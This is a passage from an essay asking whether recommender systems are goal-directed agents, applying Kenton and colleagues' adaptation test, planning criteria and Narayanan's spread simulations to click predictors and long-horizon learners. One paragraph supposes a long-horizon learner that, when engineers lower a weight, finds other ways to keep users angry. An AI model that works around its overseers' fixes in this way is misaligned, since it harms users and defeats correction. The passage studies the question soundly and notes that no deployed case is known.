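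They also use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way 25 percent of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns this and switches passes the test.

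A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process pass together, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters worked that way. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system stops adapting once engineers freeze what it has learned, but the training process would have produced a different system if the world had worked differently.

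The same reasoning applies to a frozen click predictor. If a redesign makes long videos open in a separate app, and most people stop watching them, the predictor's scores may shift a little because its inputs include users' recent histories, which change. But the rule that turns histories into scores stays the same. A recommender that engineers retrain every day would soon learn to avoid long videos.

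Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because the system seemed to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues say the system can still count as influencing people in a goal-directed way if engineers build the model from past clicks. A change in how people respond to recommendations will then change the data, which changes the model and, in turn, the recommendations.

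That conclusion seems too strong for a myopic system. Such a system will keep showing strong items if people acquire a taste for them, as in the earlier example. If each strong item instead makes the next one less appealing, a myopic system that constantly retrains will soon switch to mild items. It passes the test because it adapts to how its recommendations affect people. But it would have switched in the same way if people had lost interest for unrelated reasons, since it adjusts to current tastes without attributing changes in them to its recommendations.

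Kenton and colleagues state more carefully that only a system that adapts can be trying to influence something, so adaptation alone doesn't prove that a system is trying. To tell whether a recommender follows users' tastes or steers them, researchers could use Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison and retrain the system where recommendations have no effect on tastes.

### Does it plan over future states?

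Testing whether a system plans is a more direct way to look for steering. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists long-term planning as one of four characteristics that increase a system's agency. The paper describes this as the degree to which people have designed or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. The other three are pursuing a measurable objective, affecting the world without a person in between, and working out for itself how to reach a goal.

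"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" treats agency as a matter of degree, which suits recommenders. It lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. A click predictor scores fairly high on all of them except planning. Its designers don't specify which patterns it should use, its choices reach users without an employee checking each one, and it has a measurable objective.

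A recommender can plan without deliberating. A long-horizon learner may estimate the total future reward from showing each video and pick the one with the highest estimate, which makes it a ranking function at the moment of choice. YouTube's SlateQ worked roughly like this, using estimates of later engagement in its scores. The code that sorts the videos could be identical in a myopic system and a long-horizon one, so to tell them apart, an inspector would have to find out what the scores estimate and how engineers trained the model that produces them.

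MacDermott and colleagues proved a result that could help researchers detect goal-directedness in recommenders. Suppose recommendations can affect next month's engagement only through the state users are in at the end of this month, including their tastes, habits and followed accounts. A system must then appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards next month's engagement. Researchers could therefore look for signs of planning in how users are changing now, without waiting for next month's data. But they would have to measure everything about users that affects later engagement. They would also have to try out different recommendation strategies, which usually requires the platform's cooperation, because they couldn't calculate a goal-directedness score from watching the feed alone.

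### Five systems and three tests

| System | Does assuming a goal improve prediction? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does it plan over future states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological sort | No, "newest first" is enough | No | No |
| Frozen click predictor | Yes, for clicks, until users change | Not by itself | No |
| Continually retrained click predictor | Yes, for clicks | Yes | No |
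| Long-horizon learner | Yes, for later engagement | Yes, while it is still learning | Yes, within its horizon |
| Company that tests and selects versions | Yes, for engagement or revenue | Yes | Its staff can, but an A/B test alone doesn't |

The frozen click predictor causes the most confusion. It is no longer being trained, but it still appears to pursue clicks because training fitted it to them. Someone who watches the feed for a day will see a goal, though they would see none if they changed the conditions and waited for the predictor to adjust.

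The systems also don't form a single scale from tool to agent, because planning and adapting are separate abilities. A continually retrained click predictor adapts but doesn't plan. A long-horizon learner that engineers train and then freeze still plans, but because it no longer adapts, it will keep making small sacrifices for later engagement even after they stop increasing it.

The company most easily counts as an agent because it includes people, who can decide to wait for a long-term gain. Facebook's data scientists did this when they kept a test with fewer notifications running for a year. An A/B test only shows which version did better by the time the test ended. Narayanan adds that such tests can't detect harms that affect everyone, because the comparison group suffers them too.

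The answer may differ for newer designs. Lin and colleagues describe systems in which an agent replaces the whole recommendation process. It interprets what the user wants, keeps track of the user over time, gathers outside information and writes the final recommendation. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test for adaptation because we can tell them in words that their actions now have different effects. The same may be true of an agent built on a language model. If it responded sensibly when told this, it could pass the causal test without retraining, which a frozen click predictor can't do.

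### Which part has the goal?

A feed's click predictor and sorting rule together pursue clicks, though neither does alone. Engineers train the predictor to be accurate, so its training doesn't reward clicks themselves, and the sorting rule just ranks items by the predictor's scores.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design with the same structure. One component, the critic, learns to predict rewards, and another, the actor, takes the actions the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Together, the two components do act to get rewards. A company could make the same mistake by saying that its model "only predicts".

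Their method can also separate a goal from a means. It involves cutting the link between an outcome and whatever it leads to, then checking whether the system still pursues the outcome. Suppose watch time stopped producing advertising revenue. A recommender trained on watch time would go on maximizing it, but the company would presumably choose a new objective. Watch time is therefore the recommender's goal and the company's means of making money.

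Before 2012, YouTube's recommender optimized for clicks, which filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. YouTube then changed the objective to watch time. The old recommender could not have made that change itself, because the thumbnails were getting clicks.

These verdicts depend on what researchers include in their model. If they leave out revenue, watch time looks like the company's final goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and say that calling something a decision or a goal makes sense only relative to the chosen variables.

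### Being optimized for a goal without pursuing it

People arguing about whether recommenders are agents often confuse three properties: being optimized for a goal, representing it, and pursuing it flexibly. Facebook's old EdgeRank formula had only the first. Engineers set its weights by hand, based on what they expected people to find engaging, but the formula never estimated whether anyone would engage.

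A click predictor represents a goal in a limited sense, because it calculates the chance of a click and uses that number to choose what to show. But it may not represent the possibility that the user's tastes will change by next month. Pursuing a goal flexibly requires more, such as finding another way to get clicks when the usual one stops working. Continual retraining provides some of this flexibility, and long-horizon learning can also enable a system to give up clicks now to get more later.

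Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for goals in the internal workings of trained systems instead of relying only on their behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this doesn't remove the problem of specificity, since it is still hard to tell one goal from a slightly more detailed version of it.

A ranking function can have large effects without representing or pursuing them. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a social network and then made each user slightly less likely to see it. A 10 percent reduction hardly changed how many people the post reached, but a 20 percent reduction cut its reach to about a tenth. He says the exact numbers aren't important, but the simulation shows that a small change to a simple rule can have drastic effects once thousands of people are passing posts on, and no part of the rule has to predict those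 effects.

A system's agency is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Facebook's notification system optimized for longer-term results than a click predictor does, but it could only decide whether to send a message. A feed that ranks political news for millions of people, and optimizes only for their immediate responses, has less agency but far more opportunity to affect what they believe.

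Agency matters more for how a system will respond to attempts to fix it. If a feed promotes outrage because reshares have a high weight, lowering the weight may solve the problem. If a long-horizon learner has found that angry users return more often, it may find other ways to make them angry. No published account of a deployed system shows this happening, and claiming that a platform's recommender works this way would require evidence of planning as well as harm.

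### Does calling it an agent hide the people responsible?

Some critics argue that talk of AI agency is a myth that conceals human decisions. This worry is serious for feeds. Narayanan describes two principles that seem to guide Facebook's engineers: the system should be neutral towards most content, and the algorithm knows best what people want. Together, these let engineers avoid taking a position on what the feed should promote. "The algorithm chose it" can then sound like a complete explanation, even though employees chose the objective and the weights.

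Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible, but think we can still call the software an agent. They compare it to an employee. When an employee causes harm, the employer can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee is an agent and not a tool. They also cite a survey about fictional robots, in which people usually held the developers morally responsible, not the machines. Many users of real feeds likewise blame the company.

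Comparing a recommender to an employee understates the company's role. Employees can refuse an instruction, and they have their own motives. The company decides what a recommender maximizes, and the recommender can't share the blame.

Refusing to use the word "agent" also has a drawback. Chan and colleagues use it partly to counter the view that designers fully control what their software does. Facebook's engineers wanted people to see more posts from friends and family, but the result was more outrage. A company that assumes its recommender will do only what it intended has less reason to check for other effects. Facebook was still responsible for choosing the high reshare weight and for keeping it after the harm became clear.
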